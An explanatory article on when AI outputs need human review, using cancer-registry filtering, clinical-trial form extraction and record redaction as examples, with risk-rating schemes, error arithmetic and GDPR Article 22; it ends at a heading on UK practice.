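# When an AI's output needs human review: stakes, the AI's role in the decision, and responsibility

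## What a human in the loop is, and three tasks that need different amounts of review

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or correct an AI system's output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts and no person reviews or monitors individual outputs. All three terms have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted armed robots into those that fire only on a human command, those that a human operator can override, and those that fire without any human input.

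Most organisations that use AI today use it for more routine work, such as reading documents, filling in forms and sorting cases. They too have to decide which outputs a person must check before anyone acts on them.

### One test for the three arrangements

Many people use "human in the loop" loosely. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term to any system that includes human feedback or intervention as part of its operation. That definition covers both a clerk who must sign every letter and a manager who could in theory overrule the machine but never checks its output. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase, calls a similar definition so vague that it is practically meaningless.

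A better way to sort the cases is by whether the output can take effect before a person acts. If it cannot, the human is in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a "gate" because the process yields no effective decision without them. If the output can take effect but someone is watching who can stop or change it, the human is on the loop, and Baum and Laux call them a "switch". If it can take effect and nobody is watching individual outputs, the human is out of the loop.

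Suppose an AI drafts replies to customers and sends each one only when a clerk presses "approve". The clerk is in the loop. If each reply instead goes out automatically unless the clerk presses "stop" within sixty seconds, the clerk is on the loop. When the clerk is at lunch, no replies go out under the first design, but all of them do under the second. Baum and Laux find the same step in an influential ten-point scale of automation, where level five requires approval and level six allows a limited time for a veto. They argue that this step is a change of kind, although the scale presents it as one more increment of machine authority.

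Some examples are also doubtful under this test. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection regulator, illustrates a human in the loop with a doctor who consults an AI about an unfamiliar condition and then makes the diagnosis, which fits the test. Its example of a human on the loop is a satellite navigation system whose route the driver can alter. But the driver has to make every turn because the system can't steer the car, so by the test the driver is in the loop.

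A hospital that holds a day's outputs overnight until a nurse signs them off has a human in the loop, despite the delay. A manager who reads the logs every Friday sees the week's outputs only after they have taken effect. Baum and Laux still count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, because the manager can change how the system behaves the next week. For deciding whether a particular output needs review, it is more useful to class the manager as out of the loop, because nobody could have stopped that output. The Friday reading is then an audit, which checks a sample of outputs to estimate the error rate of the whole. Human Rights Watch was similarly strict about weapons, and classed those under very limited supervision with those under none.

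The test establishes whether a person is in the loop, but they can be there without doing anything useful. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop, yet Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who supervise AI, adopts their distinction and takes the same view of routine sign-off.

Finally, the test applies to one kind of output at a time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Asking whether that car "has a human in the loop" makes little sense. The same is true of ordinary office systems, including the first of the three below.

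### Three tasks with medical records

A cancer registry records every new cancer diagnosis in a population, so that health services and researchers can count cases and plan for them. Its main source is the pathology report, in which a specialist describes what a sample of tissue or cells showed. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, a study of a hospital registry, reports that such examinations confirm 64% to 97% of cancers. The United States alone has to register over 1.9 million new cases a year, according to *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*.

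Many pathology reports do not belong in a cancer registry, because they describe no cancer or a cancer that the registry excludes by rule. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from British Columbia: a high-grade carcinoma in the pelvis is reportable, and a basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) on the eyebrow is not. The AI classifies the text of each report as reportable or not reportable. A registrar, a specialist in cancer records, then reads the reports that the AI flags, discards the mistakes and links the rest to patients' cases.

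Reports without a flag usually go no further. Until November 2023, an outside company's filter kept them from reaching Kentucky's registry (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*). So the registrar is in the loop only for reports that the AI flags.

The second task is filling in case report forms for a clinical trial, which tests a treatment on volunteers. Staff use these forms to record the facts that the trial's plan requires about each volunteer. Most of these facts first appear in doctors' notes, laboratory results and hospital letters, so somebody has to read these documents and copy the facts across. An AI can do the copying for the staff. From a line such as "started metformin 500 mg twice daily, some nausea since Tuesday", it would fill in a drug, a dose, a frequency, a side effect and a date. The entries then go into the trial's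 database, which statisticians use to work out whether the treatment is effective and safe. If a coordinator must confirm each entry before the database accepts it, a human is in the loop. Without that step, a dose entered as 50 mg instead of 500 mg would go into the analysis with nothing in its format to show the error.

The third task is redaction. A hospital wants to share records with outside researchers and must first remove whatever identifies the patients, such as names, addresses, dates of birth and record numbers. The AI takes a full record and returns it with those details masked. The researchers who use the result have never seen the original. The next step is release, after which the hospital cannot reliably recall a copy. Masking the obvious details also does not guarantee anonymity. Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025), discussing data for training language models in *Bridging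 AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, point out that such techniques typically lack strong theoretical guarantees and that attackers may still re-identify people.

### Misses and false alarms in a batch of 1,000 reports

An AI that sorts cases can go wrong in two ways, and they rarely cost the same. Take an invented batch of 1,000 pathology reports, of which 400 are reportable and 600 are not. A reportable report that the AI fails to flag is a false negative. A report that it flags and should not have flagged is a false positive. Recall is the share of the reportable reports that it does flag:

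recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

where a true positive is a reportable report with a flag. If the AI flags 388 of the 400, it has 12 false negatives, and its recall is 388/400, or 97%.

Classifiers of this sort usually work by giving each report a score and flagging those above a cut-off. Lower the cut-off and the AI flags more reports, so it misses fewer cancers and raises more false alarms. The setting that fixes this trade is the operating point. Here are three possible ones for the same AI and the same batch:

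| Operating point | Reportable reports flagged | False negatives | False positives | Recall | Reports the registrar reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 360 | 40 | 12 | 90% | 372 |
| Middle | 388 | 12 | 60 | 97% | 448 |
| Cautious | 398 | 2 | 150 | 99.5% | 548 |

Going from strict to middle finds 28 more reportable reports and gives the registrar 76 more to read, fewer than three for each one found. Going from middle to cautious finds only 10 more and gives the registrar another 100 to read, or ten for each one found.

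Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. The strict setting classifies 948 of the 1,000 reports correctly, the middle one 928 and the cautious one 848, but the strict setting also misses 40 reportable reports. Hands and colleagues faced the same conflict with real data when they varied how heavily each kind of error counted during training. They rejected the version with the best combined score because it missed more cancers. Instead, they chose the version with the lowest false negative rate that kept false positives under 10% of the non-reportable reports, a load their reviewers could manage.

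The same terms apply to the other two tasks, though less neatly. On a case report form, a side effect that is in the notes but missing from the form is a false negative, and an entry the notes don't support is a false positive. A wrong dose is a bit of both. In redaction, a surname left visible is a false negative, and a harmless word blanked out is a false positive, as when the AI mistakes the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for somebody's name.

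### Why "always keep a human in the loop" is not yet an answer

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines human in the loop as human intervention in every decision cycle, and adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". Sometimes the obstacle is speed, as in PDPC's example of high-speed financial trading, where no person could approve each trade in time. With medical records, a person could read everything, but the obstacle is cost.

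British Columbia's cancer registry receives about 855,000 pathology reports a year, according to 2024 figures from Gondara and colleagues. It immediately excludes about 285,000, such as those of patients from outside the province, and rule-based software searches the other 570,000 for signs of a reportable tumour. Before the registry added language models to the process in January 2024, its registrars read every report the software flagged, about 127,000 a year, of which about 38,000 were false positives. At one minute per report, that is roughly 2,100 hours of reading, including about 630 hours on false positives. Reading all 570,000 would take 9,500 hours, or a year's work for five or six people.

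The minute per report is an illustrative figure from Gondara and colleagues' *Bridging AI Innovation*, used to show how much time a better tool could save. In their example, registrars must read 1,400 reports to find 1,000 reportable ones, which takes 1,400 minutes. A new tool cuts the false positives from 400 to 100 and highlights the sentences behind each flag, so each report takes thirty seconds and the whole job takes 550 minutes. Of the 850 minutes saved, only 300 come from having fewer reports to read, and the other 550 come from reading each one faster. The example assumes that a registrar who relies on the highlighted sentences notices as much as one who reads the whole report.

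That is a large assumption, because reviewers miss errors even when they have time. *Humanwashing* cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a pair can do worse than the AI alone and still beat the unaided person. Where the AI did not outperform the people, combining them brought gains. A human check may therefore add least where the AI is already stronger.

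Even a diligent reviewer cannot catch errors in reports they never open. In the invented batch at the middle setting, the registrar reads the 448 flagged reports and can weed out all 60 false positives, but the 12 false negatives are among the 552 reports that nobody opens. The registry can truthfully say it has a human in the loop, although that person cannot catch any of the missed cancers. To find those 12, someone would have to read all the unflagged reports, an average of 46 for each missed cancer. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm a missed report would cause, and knowing that a human is in the loop doesn't help decide it.

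So an organisation has to settle three questions before it can decide where to put a person in the loop. The first is the output's criticality, which is the harm a wrong output would do if nobody caught it, given how people will use it. The second is whether the AI is a tool or a decision-maker. It is a tool if its output informs a person who reaches the decision on independent grounds, and a decision-maker if its output in effect settles what happens, whoever is formally in charge. The third is who has to explain the outcome (accountability) and who may have to pay for it under the law (liability). These duties can fall on the wrong person. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, relay a warning that adding people to the loop can create a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians, and even patients, take the blame for a failure that began in the AI.

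## Rating the stakes of a wrong output

The harm from a wrong output depends on what people do with it, so rating its criticality starts with describing the use in a sentence. "Redact patient records" is too vague to rate. "Redact discharge letters so that the hospital can send them to outside researchers, who will keep copies" makes clear who will act on the output and when a mistake will leave the hospital's control. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, offers a template for such sentences in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). The template has blanks for the users, the setting, the inputs, the outputs, and how the outputs contribute to the final healthcare decision.

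The next step is to list the ways the output can be wrong and rate each one separately. A redaction tool can leave a surname visible or mask a word that identifies nobody, and these errors do very different harm. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about biopsies of the large bowel, where abnormal findings range from minor changes that need no treatment to cancer.

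Then score each error on four factors:

- Severity is the worst harm that the error could plausibly do to a person, or to a result that people rely on.
- Reversibility is whether anyone could undo the harm after discovering the error.
- Later detection is whether a step that already follows the output would catch the error in time.
- Reach is how many people the error would affect if the AI kept repeating it.

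Reach matters more for software than for staff because software tends to repeat the same error. A redaction tool that doesn't recognise double-barrelled surnames will leave all of them visible, whereas a tired clerk might overlook one.

When an organisation rates later detection, it must not count the review it is thinking of adding. Otherwise, the review would lower the rating, and the low rating would become a reason to drop the review. IMDRF likewise advises manufacturers to categorise the risk of their software before they add any controls.

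The last step is to combine the scores. One workable rule starts with severity, rated low, medium or high. The rating goes up one level if nobody could undo the harm, and up one level if a repeated error would reach many people. It goes down one level if an existing later step would probably catch the error. It can't go below low or above high. This rule is crude, but multiplying the four scores would give a number that looks more precise than it is, because the scores are only ranks and a severity of three isn't three times as bad as a severity of one. With the rule, anyone who disagrees with a rating can also see which factor produced it.

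### Ratings for the three tasks

The table below applies the rule to the three tasks with medical records. The ratings rest on three assumptions: the registry uses its data only for statistics, the trial's results will help decide whether a drug goes on sale, and the hospital releases its redacted records to outside researchers. The ratings are judgements, and someone who knows a particular registry or trial well might rate the tasks differently.

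| Task and error | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Would a later step catch it? | Reach if repeated | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry: no flag on a reportable report | Low: one case missing from the counts | Yes, while the report is on file | Sometimes, if another report on the patient gets a flag | Many: a whole type of cancer undercounted | Medium |
| Registry: flag on a report that is not reportable | Low: one case too many | Yes | Yes: a registrar has to open the report to link it to a patient | Many | Low |
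| Trial form: wrong dose or missing side effect | Medium: distorts the evidence on safety | Yes, until people act on the results | Rarely, if the wrong entry looks plausible | Many: future patients | High |
| Trial form: wrong entry in a field that no analysis uses | Low | Yes | Rarely | Few | Low |
| Redaction: surname left visible | Medium: exposes a patient's medical history | No, once the record is out | No | Many: every patient with a similar name | High |
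| Redaction: harmless word masked | Low: some information lost | Yes, from the original | Often, because the mask is visible | Many | Low |

Since registrars open only the flagged reports, their effort goes to the less critical of the registry's two errors.

Redaction rates high because many visible surnames would do little harm, but the hospital can't tell in advance which letters will matter. If the letter concerns a broken wrist, the patient may never suffer from the disclosure, but if it concerns a psychiatric admission, an employer or a relative could learn something the patient had chosen to keep private.

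A wrong dose on a trial form gets the same rating for a different reason. Staff can correct it while the trial is running, but after that it becomes part of what doctors believe about the drug and can affect patients who never took part. A wrong entry in an unused field has neither effect, so staff don't need to treat every field on the forms alike.

### One finding, three uses

The ratings would change if the uses changed, even if the AI and its error rate stayed the same. Suppose an AI reads the records of 1,000 cancer patients and extracts "no metastasis" (the cancer has not spread to other parts of the body) for 800 of them. Of those 800 entries, 2%, or 16, are wrong. The other 200 entries report a metastasis, and all of them are correct.

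A registry might use the entries to publish the share of patients whose cancer has spread. It would report 20% when the true figure is 21.6%. Health planners might care about the difference, but it wouldn't change any patient's treatment. If the registry knows that 2% of its "no metastasis" entries are wrong, it can correct the total without identifying the 16 errors.

A clinical trial might use the entries to decide who is eligible. If it excludes patients with metastases and draws 100 participants from the 800, it will on average admit two ineligible people. They would take a drug that may not suit them, and their results would make the trial's findings less reliable. A trial doctor would normally confirm that each participant is eligible before giving them the drug, but this can catch the error only if the doctor goes back to the scans instead of relying on the extracted entry.

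A clinic might use the entries to choose between surgery meant to cure the cancer and drugs that act on the whole body. In that case, 16 people could have major surgery with little chance of benefiting from it. Knowing the 2% error rate doesn't help them, because somebody has to find out which entries are wrong. Under the rule above, the statistic has medium criticality and the treatment choice high. Trial eligibility is medium if the doctor goes back to the scans and high if not.

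IMDRF applies this principle to medical software in general, and treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. In practice, the principle is hard to apply when outputs are reused. An entry that an AI extracted for a statistic stays in a database, where a colleague may find it two years later and use it to select patients. The entry doesn't show that its rating assumed a less demanding use. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) contains two rules that would help: a product with several intended uses takes the category of the most serious one, and the manufacturer must reconsider the category whenever the stated use changes. An organisation could follow these rules for extracted data by storing the intended use with each entry and requiring a new rating before anyone uses the entry for something else.

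### How the published schemes combine their factors

Most published schemes use fewer factors than the procedure above. They ask how bad the outcome could be and how much the decision rests on the software. The 2014 scheme from IMDRF sets these against each other in a grid, where category IV has the highest impact and category I the lowest:

| Patient's situation | Information used to treat or diagnose | Information drives care | Information informs care |
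|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy matters mainly for avoiding unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or preventing irreversible harm in the longer term. Software belongs in the first column if people or connected devices will act on its information immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it helps to guide the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it will not trigger action in the near term.

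In IMDRF's examples, software that itself identifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs the same kind of lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what a doctor already knows, is in category III. The patient faces the same danger in both cases, but the decision depends less on the software in the second.

The grid in effect adds the two factors, so one step down on either lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. Software used in a critical situation therefore never falls below category II, however little anyone relies on it. Later detection affects the category only indirectly, through IMDRF's remark that slower conditions give users a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. Reach hardly matters, apart from some references to public health. The grid also covers only software with a medical purpose, so it would normally exclude a redaction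 tool or a registry filter that serves only statistics.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) uses a similar pair of factors. The guidance is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Model influence is the weight of the AI's evidence relative to all the other evidence on a question. Decision consequence is how serious the harm could be if the question is answered wrongly. FDA combines them into "model risk", which rises with either one. An AI that fills in case report forms would probably be in scope, because its errors could make a study's results less reliable. The guidance is not binding, and FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

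In one of FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. A company now wants to use AI to identify low-risk participants, who will go home instead. Nothing else informs that choice, so the model's influence on the decision is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant who reacts badly at home may not get proper treatment. Model risk is therefore high.

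In the other example, an AI inspects images of vials to check that each vial contains the right volume of an injectable drug. Consequence is again high, because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But staff also measure the volume in a sample from every batch, so influence is low and the overall risk is medium. FDA's rating already counts this human check, which creates the trap described earlier. If a manufacturer took "medium" as permission to stop measuring samples, the AI's influence would rise, and so would the risk.

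Kandikatla and Radeljić use FDA's two factors, influence and consequence, and add a form of human oversight for each level of risk. They score each factor as low, medium or high and combine the scores into five risk levels. At the highest level, they want a "human in command", who keeps authority over the decision and uses the AI only for support. For example, a loan officer decides on applications that an AI has assessed. Medium to medium-high risk calls for a human in the loop. They rate an AI that predicts which students will struggle as medium-high risk, so a teacher reviews each prediction before acting on it. Low to medium risk calls for a human on the loop, such as hospital staff who monitor an AI that schedules appointments.

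Kandikatla and Radeljić's framework is the most direct published answer to when a person must check an output, but it has gaps. Medium risk falls into two bands, so a person could either approve each result for FDA's vials or just monitor. Medium can also mean high influence with low consequence, low influence with high consequence, or a middling amount of both, and these probably need different treatment. No level allows an output to go unmonitored. The framework also calls for a person to confirm or control a self-driving car's collision avoidance, although the car that Baum and Laux describe has to brake faster than anyone could intervene. Even when a high rating means that a check would be valuable, the check may not be possible. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate the framework with scenarios and do not test whether it reduces errors.

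All of these schemes include the AI's role in the decision in the rating. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show whether the rating is high because the harm is great or because the AI is in effect deciding alone. The remedies differ, so it is better to rate the harm first and assess separately who decides.

### Stakes for a conclusion instead of a patient

The regulators' schemes fit the registry and the trial forms awkwardly, because errors there mostly damage a conclusion and harm patients only if someone later relies on it. Guidance for systematic reviews, which gather and combine the existing studies on a question, fits better. In *ARISMA*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) propose stricter checking for tasks with greater "epistemic consequence", which roughly means how much the review's conclusions depend on the task. They refined the proposal through interviews with 21 researchers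 and information specialists.

They apply the idea to each field that an AI extracts from a study. Descriptive fields, such as the country or the study design, need a quick check, which may cover only a random sample. A human coder must settle interpretive fields, such as a theme or a barrier to treatment. A person must also check every number used in the analysis, such as a sample size or a count of events, against the source. A trial could sort the fields on its case report forms similarly, with doses and side effects in the strictest group.

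Moghaddam and Alipour also support their ranking with evidence about error rates. They cite one evaluation in which GPT-4 extracted data with about 80% accuracy overall, and another in which accuracy for means and standard deviations was between 24% and 56%, depending on the model and the variable. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. If the pattern holds, though, the numbers that matter most are also among those the AI gets wrong most often, and a reviewer should check them under a rule based on either harm or frequency. Cases are harder when errors are harmful but rare, or frequent but minor.

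### Severity alone, or severity times probability

The four-factor rating leaves out how often the AI is wrong. Risk management usually puts this in, by defining risk as a combination of the severity of a harm and the probability that it occurs. In its simplest form:

expected harm per output = probability that the output is wrong × harm if it is wrong

In an invented example, an organisation has enough staff to review only one of two types of AI output. Type A is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, and each error does 100 units of harm. Type B is wrong once in 20, and each error does one unit. Over 10,000 outputs of each type, A causes 100 units of harm and B causes 500. If the organisation chose by severity alone, it would review A, and its staff would read 10,000 outputs to find one error. A perfect reviewer would prevent five times as much harm by reviewing B, which the organisation would choose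 if it compared expected harm instead.

Multiplying severity by the likelihood of error helps direct reviewers' limited time to where it does the most good. In a hospital, errors in nearly any output can be severe, so a rule based on severity alone would have people reading almost every output, including those that are almost never wrong.

The case against including probability in the rating is that it is often a guess. IMDRF notes that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting it to 1. The assessor then estimates only how likely the failure is to cause harm. This separates the chance that the output is wrong from the chance that a wrong output leads to harm. The four-factor rating already includes part of the second chance, under later detection. FDA also asks companies to consider the probability of the bad outcome when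 they assess consequence, but says they should do this without regard to how they use the model.

Confirming that an error rate is low takes many checks. If people check n randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So if a hospital checks 300 redacted letters and finds no visible surnames, up to about 1% of its letters could still contain one. In the example above, an error rate of 1% for output A would mean 10,000 units of harm, 20 times as much as B. Showing that A is wrong no more than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 checks without an error.

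The organisation only needs to know whether A is wrong more or less often than once in 2,000 times, the rate at which A and B do equal harm. 6,000 checks of A without an error would be enough to justify sending the reviewers to B. With only 300, it is safer to go by severity.

The AI's own confidence can't replace these checks. Jia and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that researchers haven't agreed on the best way to calculate a confidence score. They criticise an earlier system for relying on the AI whenever its confidence was high, because some decisions are critical enough to need a person anyway. In their proposal, a clinician sees every abnormal finding, however high the AI's confidence. But the AI may report some normal bowel biopsies by itself if its confidence is high, which could save a lot of work because about 30–40% of these samples are normal.

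Criticality depends on what happens if the output is wrong, and a wrong "normal" could be a missed cancer. The proposal is therefore safe only if such errors are very rare. Although it looks like a rule based on severity, since a normal result calls for no treatment, it depends on the probability of error, which the paper is reluctant to rely on by itself. The paper does add other safeguards, such as sending a case to a clinician if the patient's history makes a normal result doubtful.

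Multiplying is also open to a moral objection that better data wouldn't remove, because it treats a hundred small harms as equal to one harm a hundred times as bad. A hospital might reasonably refuse to accept one ruinous disclosure, however many needlessly masked words that would prevent. It could give the disclosure a much larger number, but that number would only express a decision the hospital had already made.

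The two approaches agree when errors are severe and common, or mild and rare. When errors are severe but seem rare, it makes sense to start with review and relax it only after enough checked outputs show that the errors are rare. The FDA similarly asks for stricter performance criteria from high-risk models. This evidence goes out of date, so Moghaddam and Alipour require a new test whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of documents changes. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the AI.

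Mild errors that are common can cause enough expected harm to justify some action, but human review may not be the best response. If a redaction tool keeps masking "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease", fixing the tool once is cheaper than paying someone to restore the word in every letter. Where review makes sense, how much to do also depends on what each check costs and how many errors the reviewer catches.

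## Telling whether the AI is a tool or the decision-maker

Whether an AI is a tool or the decision-maker depends on how the person works with its output, not on who is formally in charge. If a doctor always does what the software suggests, the software is in effect making the decision, even if the hospital has put the doctor in charge of it. The answer can differ between two outputs of the same system.

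### Four questions about the person

Four questions usually settle the matter:

- What happens if the person does nothing?
- What does the person see besides the output?
- How often does the person overrule it?
- Does the person have the time and authority to overrule it?

If an output takes effect when nobody acts, the AI is the decision-maker for that output. The same test shows whether a person is in the loop, but here it has to cover every possible output, including cases where the AI outputs nothing. Suppose an AI clears benefit claims and a clerk pays the ones it clears. No money goes out unless the clerk acts, but a claim the AI doesn't clear stays in the queue if nobody acts, which for the claimant is much the same as a refusal.

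A person can decide independently of an AI's output only if they have other information to go on. A trial coordinator who sees the entry "metformin 50 mg" next to the doctor's note can tell that the note gives 500 mg, but one who sees only the entry has to judge whether 50 mg sounds right. The order in which people see the information also matters. Jia and colleagues distinguish a sequential workflow, where the clinician reviews the case before seeing the AI's output, from a concurrent one, where the output is available from the start. In the sequential workflow, the clinician already has their own view to compare with the output.

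An AI's explanation is a weaker basis for judging its output than the source document, because the explanation can be wrong in the same way as the output. *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price, 2024) describes work by Lakkaraju and Farronato on physicians who received explanations of an AI's recommendations. The physicians did better than the AI alone when they received a lot of accurate information, but worse when they received a little accurate information or a lot of partly accurate information.

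The overrule rate is easy to measure and easy to misread. It depends on how often the AI is wrong and on the catch rate, which is the share of its errors that the reviewer notices and corrects:

overrule rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs overruled

When a reviewer rarely overrules an AI, it can mean that the AI is good or that the reviewer is careless. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of its outputs, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors and never changes a correct output. The reviewer overrules 4% of the outputs. If the AI improves until only 0.5% of its outputs are wrong, the same reviewer overrules 0.4%. But a careless reviewer who catches only 8% of the original AI's errors would also overrule 0.4%. An organisation needs to audit the AI's errors to tell the two cases apart. If the AI is known to make mistakes and nobody has overruled it in thousands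 of outputs, it is the decision-maker.

Simple arithmetic often shows whether a reviewer has enough time. A coordinator who has two hours to confirm 400 entries has 18 seconds for each, which is enough to read the entry but rarely enough to find the passage it came from. Whether the reviewer has the authority to disagree is harder to see. A clerk who has to justify disagreeing with the AI in writing, but not agreeing with it, will learn to agree. The reviewer's instructions also matter. Price notes that designers may want the doctor in the loop to make the whole system more accurate, while patients would rather the doctor put their own case first. A doctor who puts the patient's case first has more reason to depart from the AI.

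The AI is a tool only if its output waits for a person who has enough information to reach a different conclusion, and the time and authority to act on it. How often reviewers overrule the AI is evidence of whether this works in practice. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another, since a reviewer with plenty of time still can't check an entry against a note they don't have. If the AI's role remains unclear, it is safer to assume that it is the decision-maker, because wrongly assuming this leads to some unnecessary review, while wrongly treating the AI as a tool lets errors through.

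### What the levels of automation add

Engineers have long used a ten-level scale for how much a computer decides. Its best-known version is in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Baum and Laux found the step from approval to veto on this scale. The last column below adds the first of the four questions.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
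|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or only one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer's choice takes effect |
| 7–9 | Acts, and informs the person always, on request, or when it chooses | The computer's choice takes effect |
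| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The computer's choice takes effect |

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. They suggest choosing the level of automation for each stage by looking first at how it affects the people doing the work, for example whether they lose skill or stop paying attention. The next considerations are how reliable the automation is and the consequences of its errors.

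The scale describes how a system is designed, so it puts a doctor who weighs a suggestion and one who always accepts it at the same level, 4. The four stages are more helpful because they can show when a decision is effectively made during the analysis. A program that gives each loan applicant a score only analyses information, and the bank still chooses what to do. But if the bank refuses everyone below a certain score, the analysis already determines who is refused.

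### A filter plays both roles

The cancer registry's filter is a tool when it flags a report, because the report then goes to a registrar, who can read the whole text and discard it. Registrars often do this. About 30% of the flags from British Columbia's older software were false positives, which registrars would have had to discard.

The same filter is the decision-maker for the reports it leaves unflagged. Those reports go no further unless someone acts, and the registrar doesn't see them, so can't overrule the filter even with the authority to do so. On the ten-level scale, the filter is at about level 4 for flagged reports. It is at about level 8 for unflagged reports, because anyone who asked could still look them up.

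An overrule rate for the whole process would hide this. In the invented batch of 1,000 reports at the middle setting, the registrar overrules the filter only on flagged reports, but the overall rate of 6% looks like active supervision.

Replacing the filter with a ranking doesn't solve the problem, because the registrar's workload then determines the cutoff. Suppose the AI sorts all 1,000 reports by score and the registrar reads from the top until the week is over. If there is time for 448 reports, the result is the same as at the middle setting. In a busy week with time for only 372, the result is the same as at the strict setting, and 28 more reportable reports go unread.

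The other two record tasks also contain filters, though less obvious ones. A coordinator who only confirms the entries on a case report form won't catch a side effect that the AI overlooked, because there is no entry to confirm. Someone who checks only the masks in a redacted letter can restore a harmless word but won't check a surname that the AI failed to mask. In both tasks, unless the reviewer reads the whole source, the AI is a tool for what it presents and the decision-maker for what it leaves out. A missing side effect and a visible surname are also among the errors rated high for criticality.

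An AI that filters cases can make the final decision on both positive and negative ones. *Human involvement in AI-driven digital pathology pathways* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) discusses an AI that sorts cell samples into eight groups to look for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The AI handles samples that are clearly positive, clearly negative or too poor to use, and a pathologist reviews the equivocal ones. This reduced pathologists' work by 66% in a research group in which half the patients had the condition, and the developers expect a reduction of about 57% in ordinary use. The developers preferred this arrangement to full automation, which performed less well than experienced pathologists.

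The pathologists therefore see only the cases that the AI rates as doubtful, so a sample that it misclassifies with high confidence never reaches them. The AI was the decision-maker for about two-thirds of the samples in that research group.

### Credit scores and Article 22 of the GDPR

Several laws make the same distinction. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.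 Automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, are more restricted and normally require explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the article by adding an employee who signs off every result. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and sends them to banks and other firms. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret, and maintained that the firms it supplied made the actual decisions.

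The Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and the calculation was fully automatic. The score significantly affected applicants because, according to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

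The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In terms of the four questions, the bank's staff saw the score without its basis and rarely departed from it. The finding concerned low scores, and a high score may not have guaranteed a loan. The score could therefore have been the decision-maker for refusals and only a tool for approvals, much like the registry's filter.

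Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in a package to simplify digital law, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise draft in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) restored the prohibition with its exceptions and clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks with the European Parliament can start only once it adopts its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the Council and Parliament agree, the original Article 22 remains in force.

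### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

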